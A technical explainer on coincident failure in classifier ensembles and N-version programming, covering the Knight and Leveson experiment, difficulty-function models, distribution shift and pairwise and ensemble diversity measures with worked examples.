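# Diversity and coincident failure in classifier ensembles under distribution shift

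## What coincident failure is and why ensembles depend on it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and nearly all of them make errors on new inputs. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that all receive the same input, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. Two common rules are majority voting and probability averaging. In a majority vote, each member picks a class, and the class with more than half of the votes wins. In probability averaging, each member gives a probability for every class, and the rule picks the class with the highest mean probability. The two rules can disagree. If three members put the probability of pneumonia at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority vote is for "pneumonia",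 but averaging picks "no pneumonia" because the mean probability of pneumonia is 0.38.

A vote can correct one member's error only where enough other members are right. Its value therefore depends on coincident failure, which means that two or more members are wrong on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. (Averaging has a small loophole. If two members each give the true class 0.4 and two different wrong classes 0.6, both are wrong, yet the true class has the highest mean.)

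Suppose three ensemble members are each right on 60% of inputs in a two-class problem, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's failure on an input doesn't change the others' chances of failing. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority vote is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 64.8%. Accuracy rises to 68.3% with five such members and to about 98% with 101. Voting reduces accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. Three independent members with 40% accuracy produce a vote that is right only 35.2% of the time.

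Independence is an assumption about where the errors fall, and the accuracy of the members does not settle that. A correctness table makes the point visible. It has one row per input and one column per member, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For ten inputs and three members at 60%, the table contains twelve zeros, and the vote depends entirely on how they line up:

| Position of the twelve errors | Inputs the vote gets wrong | Vote accuracy |
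|---|---|---|
| All three wrong on one input, one member wrong on each of the other nine | 1 | 90% |
| All three wrong on the same four inputs | 4 | 60% |
| Exactly two wrong on each of six inputs | 6 | 40% |

Three copies of a single classifier would produce the middle row. In the last row the vote is worse than every member in it.

### Gain over what?

An ensemble's gain is its accuracy minus that of a baseline, so a reported gain means little until the baseline is known. The baseline can be the average member, the best member, or a single larger model that takes as much compute to run as the whole ensemble. Suppose three members score 90%, 84% and 78%, their vote scores 88%, and a single model three times the size of a member scores 89%. The ensemble is then 4 points better than the average member, but 2 points worse than the best member and 1 point worse than the larger model. It is the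 right choice only for someone who has already spent the training budget and can't identify the best member on separate test data.

The mean member is an easy baseline for an ensemble to beat, and on some scores the ensemble can't do worse. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) explains why for deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of neural networks that share a design but start training from different random weights. Its example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, where lower is better. On any input, the mean Brier score of the members minus the Brier score of the averaged prediction equals the variance of the members' predictions. Variance is never negative, so averaging never does worse than the mean member on this score, and it does better whenever the members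 disagree. On accuracy, averaging can do worse than the mean member, as the last row of the table shows.

An ensemble may offer little improvement over a single larger model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image networks, each trained from a different random start, with one wider network of the same family. The two reached nearly the same Brier score, and they improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same photographs.

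### N-version programming and the experiment of 1986

Software engineers faced the same question in systems where errors can kill people. Running three copies of a program protects against a broken processor but not against a mistake in the code, because every copy contains the mistake and fails on the same inputs. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, replaces the copies with separately written programs. N teams work from one specification without talking to each other, all N versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. Proponents hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million, and a vote among three fails on about three in a million. Engineers could then build very reliable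 systems from programs of ordinary quality. They put the method into use before it was proven. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair in Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that each student worked alone in Pascal from the same specification, with fifteen sample inputs for debugging. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set would have filtered out shared mistakes before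 the experiment began. Finally, all 27 versions ran on one million random inputs, and a version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Taken singly the versions were very good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took the observed failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and worked out how often failures should coincide by chance:

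- the probability that no version fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇);
- the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of P₀ · pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ);
- the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the versions failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 coincident failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. They rejected independence at the 99% level. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. Independence predicts 0.3 shared failures for this pair, but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

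Distance between the teams evidently did not prevent shared mistakes. The same mistake could also produce different patterns of failure. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

The data behind this famous negative result also show that voting improved reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that the average 2-out-of-3 system, which takes a majority vote of three versions, was about an order of magnitude more reliable than the average single version. Their earlier note, *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), gives averages of 698 failures per million inputs for a single version and 37 for a vote of three, a ratio of 19. The ratio drops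 to 11 without the worst version. Coincident failure therefore removed a large part of the promised gain, but a good deal of it remained.

However, the average over all possible triples does not show how reliable a particular triple is, and some triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions. For example, versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 inputs, so any triple that contains both fails on at least those inputs, whatever the third version does. On their own, 18 of the 27 versions failed on fewer than 323 inputs. Six versions never failed, so no vote could have beaten the best member. The gain in this experiment is therefore only over the mean member, which is still useful when nobody can tell beforehand which versions are flawless.

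Avizienis and some of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that a NASA-led team had since built 20 versions by a method close to the critics' own and had also rejected independence. Bishop (1995) raises a better objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, which is that many steps in the launch program combine many conditions with a logical OR. An OR hides a wrong condition whenever another condition is true, so errors in different versions tend to cause failures on the same inputs, those where no other condition is true. He suggests that the launch problem may be something of a worst case for this effect. The task may therefore explain part of the excess in coincident failures in 1986. But the later NASA programs left little room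 for such hiding, and their failures coincided too.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They replaced the students with AI coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write and test code. Their combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test.

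| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures per million, single version | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |

Both findings recur, though the gain is much smaller, a factor of three. A good part of that gain comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures in the experiment. Without it, the mean for single versions falls to about 173. A vote of three is good at suppressing such an outlier but does little about mistakes that many versions share. Ron and colleagues found groups of programs, across different agents and languages, that failed on exactly the same inputs.

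The equal-cost baseline also applies in software engineering, where the question is whether three versions are better value than one very careful version. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that they are, assuming that the advantage of voting grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst of the 1986 versions one at a time. The ratio of the single-version failure rate to the voted failure rate mostly rose, though unevenly, as Hatton's argument requires. In the data from the NASA programs, it tended to fall. They concluded that one cannot know in advance which trend will hold, and that the dependence between failures has to be measured.

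### From programs to neural networks

Neural networks were an obvious place to apply the idea because researchers had already combined them to improve accuracy, and training another network costs far less than hiring another team of programmers. In the 1990s Noel Sharkey and Derek Partridge described such combinations in the terms of software engineering. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, extended this approach in work on fault diagnosis for a diesel engine. They complained that much earlier research generated networks blindly, by varying the starting weights, the layout or the training data, and then concentrated on how to combine the outputs. They wanted builders to look for networks that fail on different inputs. By this standard, two networks with quite different weights have no diversity if they fail on the same inputs.

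Sharkey and Sharkey sorted ensembles into four levels by their coincident failures on a test set. At level 1, no two networks fail on the same input. At level 2, some do, but the majority is always right. At level 3, the majority is sometimes wrong, but for every input at least one network is right, so a better rule than majority vote might still find the answer. At level 4, some inputs are misclassified by every network. The scheme is coarser than later numerical measures, but it correctly makes the level depend on the test set as well as the networks, so the same networks may be at a different level on other inputs.

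### When the inputs are not those of the training data

The NASA programs give an early example of how much this matters. They processed readings from motion sensors, and the experimenters ran the same programs in six conditions with different simulated sensor failures. Littlewood and colleagues calculated from the results that a 2-out-of-3 vote cut failures, compared with the average single version, by a factor of about 2 in one condition and 64 in another.

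Such a change, called distribution shift, is a difference between training and use in the inputs or in the relationship between inputs and labels. Test data are called in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and shifted otherwise. Different kinds of shift affect coincident failure differently, so it is useful to distinguish them.

In some distribution shifts, only the inputs change, and the correct label for any given input stays the same. Abe and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes photographs from elsewhere, and on pictures with artificial blur or fog. An ensemble's members may lose accuracy on the same pictures or on different ones, and testing is needed to find out which because the definition of the shift doesn't determine it.

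The rate of coincident failure can change when class frequencies change, even if the ensemble members and the appearance of each class stay the same. A hospital that sees pneumonia in 5% of its X-rays in summer may see it in 30% in winter. If two members are wrong together on 10% of the pneumonia cases and 1% of the others, their rate of coincident failure rises from 1.45% in summer to 3.7% in winter.

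The labelling rule can change. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure threshold for recording hypertension, the correct label changes for patients between the old and new thresholds. Ensemble members that learned the old rule well will all misclassify these patients. The better they learned it, the more their failures coincide, and voting among them does not correct the errors.

Finally, an input may belong to none of the classes an ensemble was trained on. CIFAR-10, for example, has classes for cars and trucks but not bicycles. If an ensemble trained on it receives a photograph of a bicycle, every available answer is wrong, so every member fails and no combination of their answers can be right. The members may still disagree, and that disagreement can serve as a warning if the system has some way to withhold its answer.

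## Why independently built classifiers still fail together

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked alone, but their programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown why this can happen. If some inputs are harder than others, programs can be expected to fail together even when their developers share nothing.

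*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) illustrates why independently built versions fail together with the example of flight control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to handle than level flight in calm air. Someone who sees one version fail, and knows nothing else about the input, should suspect that the input was hard. Other versions are then more likely to fail on it too, even though no version has influenced another.

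### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee treat the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs a given development process could produce. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. Inputs also arrive at random, some more often than others. Software engineers call an input a demand and call the list of input frequencies the demand profile.

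Suppose two teams each build a version by the same process, in complete isolation.

1. On a given input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), independently of the other. Both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that both versions fail on it is therefore E[θ²], the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, with each input counted according to its frequency.
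3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Hence E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, and its square is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. On any realistic task, two versions from the same process will therefore fail together more often, on average, than if their failures were independent, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

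Dividing E[θ²] by E[θ] gives the probability that one version fails when the other has failed. This is the average difficulty of the inputs on which failures occur, so it can't exceed the difficulty of the hardest input.

### A worked example

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and a process that can produce only four programs.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
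| Frequency of the input | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | right | fails | right | fails | right |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | right | right | fails | fails | right |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | right | right | fails | fails | right |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | right | right | right | right | fails |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

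The difficulty of x3 is 0.6 because programs 2 and 3 fail on it, and the process produces one of them with probability 0.2 + 0.4. The frequency-weighted average of the bottom row is 0.0058, which is the failure rate of a single version. The same average of the squared difficulties is 0.0037, which is the probability that two versions fail together. If versions failed independently, that probability would be 0.0058² = 0.0000336, about 110 times smaller. Once one version has failed, the other fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058 = 0.638.

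The rate at which both versions fail is the right figure for a two-channel reactor protection system, because either channel can shut the plant down. A classifier ensemble usually takes a vote, and a vote among three fails if at least two members fail. On an input of difficulty θ this happens with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is smaller than θ when θ is below one half and larger when θ is above it. In the example, x3 and x4 are above one half and account for nearly all failures, so the vote fails at a rate of 0.0063, slightly more than a single version. Voting is therefore useless here, even though the same process yields a useful two-channel protection system. With a very large number of versions, the vote would fail on x3 and x4 every time, and its failure rate would approach 0.0085.

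### An average over all possible pairs

The figure of 0.0037 is an average over every pair the process could produce, and no actual pair has that rate. If one team writes program 4 and the other writes anything else, which happens 42% of the time, the two versions never fail together. If both teams write program 2 or 3, which happens 36% of the time, the versions fail together at a rate of 0.0085, well above the failure rate of the average single version. The other combinations give 0.0005, 0.0045 or 0.0055. The model can help someone choose a development process, but a builder who already has two versions needs to test them.

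The average failure rate can also understate the benefit of adding a second version. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical process whose single versions fail once in 1,000 inputs on average, but the worst 1% fail more than once in 100. Pairs from this process fail together once in 2,000 inputs on average, and 99% of pairs do so no more than once in 1,000. The second version only halves the average failure rate, but it lowers the limit that a builder can be 99% confident of staying within by a factor of ten. This could happen if the good versions all share certain faults while the poor ones have additional faults scattered over different inputs.

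### Distribution shift as a change in the demand profile

The difficulty function θ depends on how the classifiers are developed, and the demand profile depends on where they are used. A shift that changes how often inputs occur, but not their correct answers, alters the profile and leaves θ unchanged. Two such shifts can have very different effects, as in the five-input example. In the first, every input except the easy x1 becomes 50 times more frequent. In the second, x1 makes up half of all inputs, x2 and x5 make up a quarter each, and x3 and x4 disappear.

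| Input mix | One version fails | Both of two fail | One fails, given that the other failed | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0058 | 0.0037 | 0.638 | 0.0063 |
| All but x1 become 50 times more frequent | 0.29 | 0.185 | 0.638 | 0.313 |
| x1 half, x2 and x5 a quarter each | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.061 |

When every hard input becomes 50 times more frequent, single and joint failure rates both rise by a factor of 50, so the ratio of joint to single failures stays at 0.638. A second version is exactly as likely as before to be correct when the first fails. However, the joint failure rate predicted under independence rises by a factor of 2,500, to 0.084. Joint failures were 110 times more frequent than independence predicted before the shift, but are only 2.2 times more frequent after it. Measuring diversity by this excess would therefore wrongly suggest that the versions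 had become much more diverse.

In the last row, a single version fails 17 times as often as it originally did, yet redundancy works better than before. Voting now removes more than a third of the errors because only a minority of programs fail on the inputs that have become common. The gain from voting under a shift therefore depends on which hard inputs become common, rather than on how much accuracy the members lose.

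The calculation requires the difficulty of every input that the shift makes frequent, which limits its practical use. If testing included no fogged photographs, for example, nobody has measured their difficulty.

A change in the labelling rule changes the difficulty function itself. Let x1 stand for a large group of easy inputs that every program answers correctly, and suppose that the correct answer changes for part of this group, equal to 1% of all inputs. The difficulty of that part rises from 0 to 1. The single failure rate rises from 0.0058 to 0.0158 and the joint rate from 0.0037 to 0.0137, so when one program fails, the other now also fails with probability 0.87.

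### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Imposing such differences on purpose is called forced diversity. Each method has a difficulty function of its own, θ_A and θ_B. On a given input x both versions fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

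P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Negative covariance is hard to achieve even with methods that have opposite strengths. Suppose that 80% of inputs have a difficulty of zero for both methods. Another 10% have difficulty 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the last 10% have the reverse. Each method then fails on 6% of inputs. Two versions built by the same method fail together on 2.6% of inputs, and a mixed pair, with one version from each method, on 1.0%. Independence would give 0.36%. The covariance is positive for the mixed pair because the same 80% of inputs are easy for both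 methods. If a shift removed those inputs, a mixed pair would fail together on 5% of inputs, compared with 9% under independence, and the covariance would be negative. Its sign therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the methods.

Littlewood and Miller used two sets of data to calculate the correlation between difficulty functions. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived.

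Mixing methods can help without negative covariance. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be below zero, and multiplying out the square gives

E[θ_A · θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

Two versions built by different methods, A and B, fail together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If those two pairs are equally good, mixing the methods can't make joint failure more frequent. Littlewood and Miller extend this to larger systems that work as long as at least one version works. With five versions and three equally good methods, splitting the versions two, two and one among the methods is better than splitting them three, one and one.

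Mixing methods A and B is guaranteed to be at least as good as using either one twice if all-A pairs and all-B pairs are equally good. Equal accuracy of single versions is not enough. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, call Eckhardt and Lee's result the worst case, but this is true only when mixed pairs are compared with the average of the two same-method pairs. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, on which versions built by A fail with probability 0.05 and 0.15, and versions built by B with probability 0 and 0.20. Single versions fail at a rate of 0.10 under either method. All-A pairs fail together at a rate of 0.0125, all-B pairs at 0.020 and mixed pairs at 0.015, so the best choice is to use A twice. B would be an even worse choice if it were also less accurate than A.

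Littlewood and colleagues point out that a majority vote among three equally reliable methods can be less reliable than a vote among three versions built by one of them. For example, 30% of inputs might be hard, split equally into three groups. Method A always fails on groups 1 and 2, B on groups 2 and 3, and C on groups 1 and 3, and none fails anywhere else. Each method fails on 20% of inputs, as does a vote among three versions by A. A vote among A, B and C fails on all 30%, because two of the three are wrong on every hard input. A two-channel protection system, which fails only when both channels fail, would still benefit from combining A and B, because they fail together on 10% of inputs, compared with 20% for two versions by A.

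### Teams that influence each other

Both models assume that the teams are isolated, which real projects rarely achieve. If one team reports an ambiguity in the specification, the manager will normally send a correction to every team. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) add such common influences to the models, treating each as a random quantity and assuming that the versions are independent once its value is known.

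Suppose a specification is equally likely to be clear or ambiguous about an input x. A version fails on x with probability 0.1 if the specification is clear and 0.5 if it is ambiguous, so the difficulty of x, the overall probability that a version fails on it, is 0.3. If two teams had separate specifications, each independently clear or ambiguous, both versions would fail on x with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If the teams share a specification, that probability is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², or 0.13. Salako and Strigini's general formula adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's two: the covariance that common influences create on each input, averaged over inputs.

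If two teams work in the same way, replacing a common influence with two independent draws from the same distribution lowers the average rate of joint failure or leaves it unchanged, provided nothing else changes. For example, testing each team's version on its own randomly chosen set of cases gives an average joint failure rate no higher than testing both on one such set. Dropping the tests would also remove the common influence, but the rule does not cover that change because each version would keep more of its faults. If the teams work differently, the rule also requires that the influence affect both in the same direction.

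Dependence between teams can also be useful. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, describes a manager who waits for one team to choose between two algorithms and then orders the other team to use the alternative. The second team's work depends on the first team's choice, but this can make joint failure less likely. Communication between teams can also help if it makes each version more reliable. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because keeping teams apart would have restricted the exchanges between software and system engineers that protect against errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object that this reasoning treats a trade-off as a choice between complete isolation and no diversity.

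### From programming teams to training runs

These models describe programs that people write, so applying them to trained classifiers is an argument by analogy. They fit deep ensembles more closely than they fit software. Once the training set is fixed, only the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and the difficulty of a photograph is the share of all possible training runs that misclassify it. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume that programs were developed independently, but training runs are independent by construction because they draw their random numbers independently. Their formula gives the average rate at which two runs fail together.

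The difficulty function is also easier to measure for classifiers than for software. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate it for a new software project, because this would take many independently developed programs. Someone building small networks can train ten. If three of the ten misclassify a photograph, its estimated difficulty is 0.3. Squaring 0.3 tends to overstate the chance that two runs fail together, because it includes pairing a run with itself. A better estimate is the share of distinct pairs in which both fail, which here is (3 × 2)/(10 × 9) = 0.067.

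The benefit of repeated runs depends on how difficulty is spread over the inputs. If every run of a 90% accurate design fails on the same tenth of the photographs, two runs fail together on 10% of them. If every photograph instead has difficulty 0.1, meaning each run independently has a 10% chance of misclassifying it, two runs fail together on only 1%. Real designs should fall between these two cases.

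Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to members that differ in design or training data. Combining such members helps to the extent that different inputs are hard for each, and a difference in design is weak evidence of that. Strigini makes the same point about software. Engineers may know that two methods lead to different types of fault in the code, but they can't infer from this which inputs will fail. He finds neither a mathematical basis nor enough evidence for assuming that more varied faults produce more varied failures. The number and arrangement of a network's layers seem to be at least as poor a guide to which photographs it will misclassify.

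The analogy needs most care where members share training data. Salako and Strigini explain that whether two developments count as independent depends on what is treated as already fixed. For a builder who already has a training set, the set is fixed and repeated runs on it are independent. Its gaps and wrong labels make certain inputs difficult. Salako and Strigini treat programmers who went to similar schools in the same way, since their common blind spots make some inputs hard for all of them. For someone planning a project who has not yet collected data, the training set is a random common influence, and sharing it adds to the expected rate of joint failure.

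By their rule, two separately collected training sets would be better than one shared set, provided that each is as large and as good as the shared one. Splitting an existing set in half does not meet this condition, because each member then learns from fewer examples and will probably fail more often. Other shared influences are easier to overlook. Members may start from the same pretrained network, or a builder may tune all of them on one validation set.

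The basic models don't fully cover two common ways of building ensembles. They represent only whether each member is right or wrong, but when an ensemble averages probabilities, the result also depends on how confident the members are. The models also assume that members are drawn independently, which isn't true of members trained to correct each other's errors. Such training might make joint failures rarer than they would be if the members failed independently.

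### Bounds for a particular pair

*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) analyzes the specific pair of versions a builder has, rather than the average pair. For two finished versions, the failure probability on each input is 0 or 1, and the rate of joint failure equals the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures. Calculating the joint rate exactly would require knowing how both versions behave on every possible input. Testers usually have less detailed information, such as how often each version fails on certain groups of inputs. *Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2003) shows how to use such information to calculate upper and lower bounds on the joint rate.

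Suppose 90% of photographs are clear and 10% are blurred. Member A fails on 1% of the clear ones and 30% of the blurred ones, and member B fails on 3% and 10%. Two members can't fail together more often than the better one fails. Applying this to each group gives an upper bound on the joint failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The overall failure rates, 3.9% for A and 3.7% for B, give a looser bound of 3.7%.

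Assuming that failures are independent within each group gives a lower end of 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.33%, more than twice the 0.14% that follows from assuming independence overall. Difficulty usually varies within a group too, which makes joint failures more frequent, so Littlewood and colleagues advise regulators to accept no claim below 0.33%. This figure is not a strict lower bound, because failures within a group could be negatively related.

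The same rates can be applied to a new mix of inputs. If half of the photographs were blurred, the range would move from 0.33–1.9% to 1.5–5.5%. This assumes that the photographs in each group are as hard to classify in use as they were in the test. Such bounds are useful when two suppliers have tested their classifiers separately. If both classifiers can be run on the same labelled inputs, the joint failures in each group can be counted directly.

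## Computing diversity from a table of right and wrong answers

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten of the many ways to turn counts of joint failures into a diversity score. The ten measures come from fields including biological taxonomy and software engineering. All of them use only a table of right and wrong answers, so they don't reflect how confident each member was.

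### Counting the cells

1. Run every member on the same labelled inputs, leaving out any that served in training.
2. Enter the results in a correctness table, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. For each pair of members, count the inputs that both get right (N₁₁), that only the first gets right (N₁₀), that only the second gets right (N₀₁) and that both get wrong (N₀₀).
4. For each input, count the members that are wrong. Call this number w.

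An ensemble of L members has L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so three members make 3 pairs and ten members make 45.

Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with 30 inputs and three members, here called A, B and C. In the table below, 110 stands for inputs that A and B get right and C gets wrong.

| Pattern (A, B, C) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

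Each member is right on 18 inputs, or 60%. On 17 inputs, at least two members are right, so a majority vote is 56.7% accurate, slightly less than each member alone.

We get the four counts for a pair by adding the counts of the matching patterns. A and B are both right in patterns 111 and 110, so N₁₁ = 7 + 7 = 14. They are both wrong in patterns 001 and 000, so N₀₀ = 8 + 0 = 8.

### Four measures for pairs

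- **Q-statistic:** (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁). It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence, and lower values mean more diversity. For A and B it is (14 × 8 − 4 × 4) / (14 × 8 + 4 × 4) = 96/128 = 0.75.
- **Correlation:** the numerator of Q divided by the square root of the product of four totals, namely how many inputs each member gets right and how many each gets wrong. Lower values mean more diversity. For A and B it is 96 / √(18 × 12 × 18 × 12) = 0.44. Correlation always has the same sign as Q and is never further from zero.
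- **Disagreement:** (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N, where N is the number of inputs. This is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two is right, and higher values mean more diversity.
- **Double fault:** N₀₀ / N, the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Lower values mean more diversity.

The score for an ensemble is the average over all its pairs.

| Pair | N₁₁ | N₁₀ | N₀₁ | N₀₀ | Q | Correlation | Disagreement | Double fault |
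|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −0.72 | −0.39 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mean | | | | | −0.158 | −0.065 | 0.511 | 0.144 |

The mean Q is slightly negative, which suggests that failures coincide a little less often than chance would predict. But A and B each fail on 12 inputs, 8 of which are the same. Anyone judging an ensemble should therefore ask for each pair's Q, since an average can hide two members that are nearly duplicates.

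### Six measures for the whole ensemble

The other six measures use w, the number of members that are wrong on an input. In the example, w is 0 on seven inputs, 1 on ten, 2 on thirteen and 3 on none.

**Entropy** is the average over all inputs of the smaller of w and L − w, divided by the largest value it can take. Higher values mean more diversity. Despite its name, the formula contains no logarithm. With three members, an input counts 1 if some members are right and others are wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the example gives 23/30 = 0.767.

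**Kohavi-Wolpert variance** is the average of w(L − w)/L². The 23 inputs without unanimity contribute 2/9 each, which gives 0.170. Higher values mean more diversity. (Kuncheva and Whitaker's list of results has the values for entropy and Kohavi-Wolpert variance the wrong way round, and prints 0.7767 where the formula gives 0.7667.)

**Kappa** comes from psychology and the social sciences, where it measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If D is the mean disagreement and p the mean accuracy, kappa is 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)). Here it is 1 − 0.511/0.48 = −0.065. Kappa is 0 for independent members of equal accuracy, and lower values mean more diversity.

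**Difficulty variance** is the variance, over inputs, of the share of members that are right. It estimates the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula from the few members available. If the members tend to fail on the same inputs, the share is close to 0 on some inputs and close to 1 on others, so the variance is high. Lower values mean more diversity. In the example, the difficulty variance is 0.070.

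In *Software Diversity*, Partridge and Krzanowski (1997) proposed the remaining two measures for software with several versions and suggested neural networks as a cheap way to produce such versions.

**Generalised diversity (GD)** is 1 − p(2)/p(1), where p(1) is the probability that a randomly picked member fails on a random input, and p(2) is the probability that two different members picked at random both fail on it. In the example, p(1) is the mean error of 0.4 and p(2) is the mean double fault of 0.144, so GD is 0.639. The ratio p(2)/p(1) is the probability that a second member fails given that the first has failed. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this probability from the difficulty function.

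**Coincident failure diversity (CFD)** is the average score over the inputs on which at least one member fails. An input on which w of the L members fail scores (L − w)/(L − 1). With three members, the score is 1 for one failure, ½ for two and 0 for three. In the example, CFD is (10 × 1 + 13 × ½)/23 = 0.717. Higher values of both GD and CFD mean more diversity.

GD and CFD average the same scores, (L − w)/(L − 1), but GD counts each input once for every member that fails on it. The thirteen inputs with two failures therefore count double, and GD is (10 × 1 + 26 × ½)/36 = 0.639. Inputs with more failures score lower and weigh more in GD, so GD can't exceed CFD. If no member ever fails, GD is undefined and CFD is 0 by convention, so a CFD of 0 can mean either that no member fails or that the members always fail together.

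### Measures that repeat each other

Several of the ten measures contain the same information. With D for mean disagreement, p for mean accuracy and e = 1 − p for mean error, the following equations hold for any correctness table:

- double fault = e − D/2
- Kohavi-Wolpert variance = D(L − 1)/(2L)
- difficulty variance = p × e − Kohavi-Wolpert variance
- kappa = 1 − D/(2pe)
- GD = D/(2e)

Kuncheva and Whitaker prove the relation between disagreement and Kohavi-Wolpert variance, and derive the one for kappa. The other relations follow from the same counts. For example, the errors of two members add up to N₁₀ + N₀₁ + 2N₀₀. Dividing by N and averaging over all pairs gives 2e = D + 2 × double fault.

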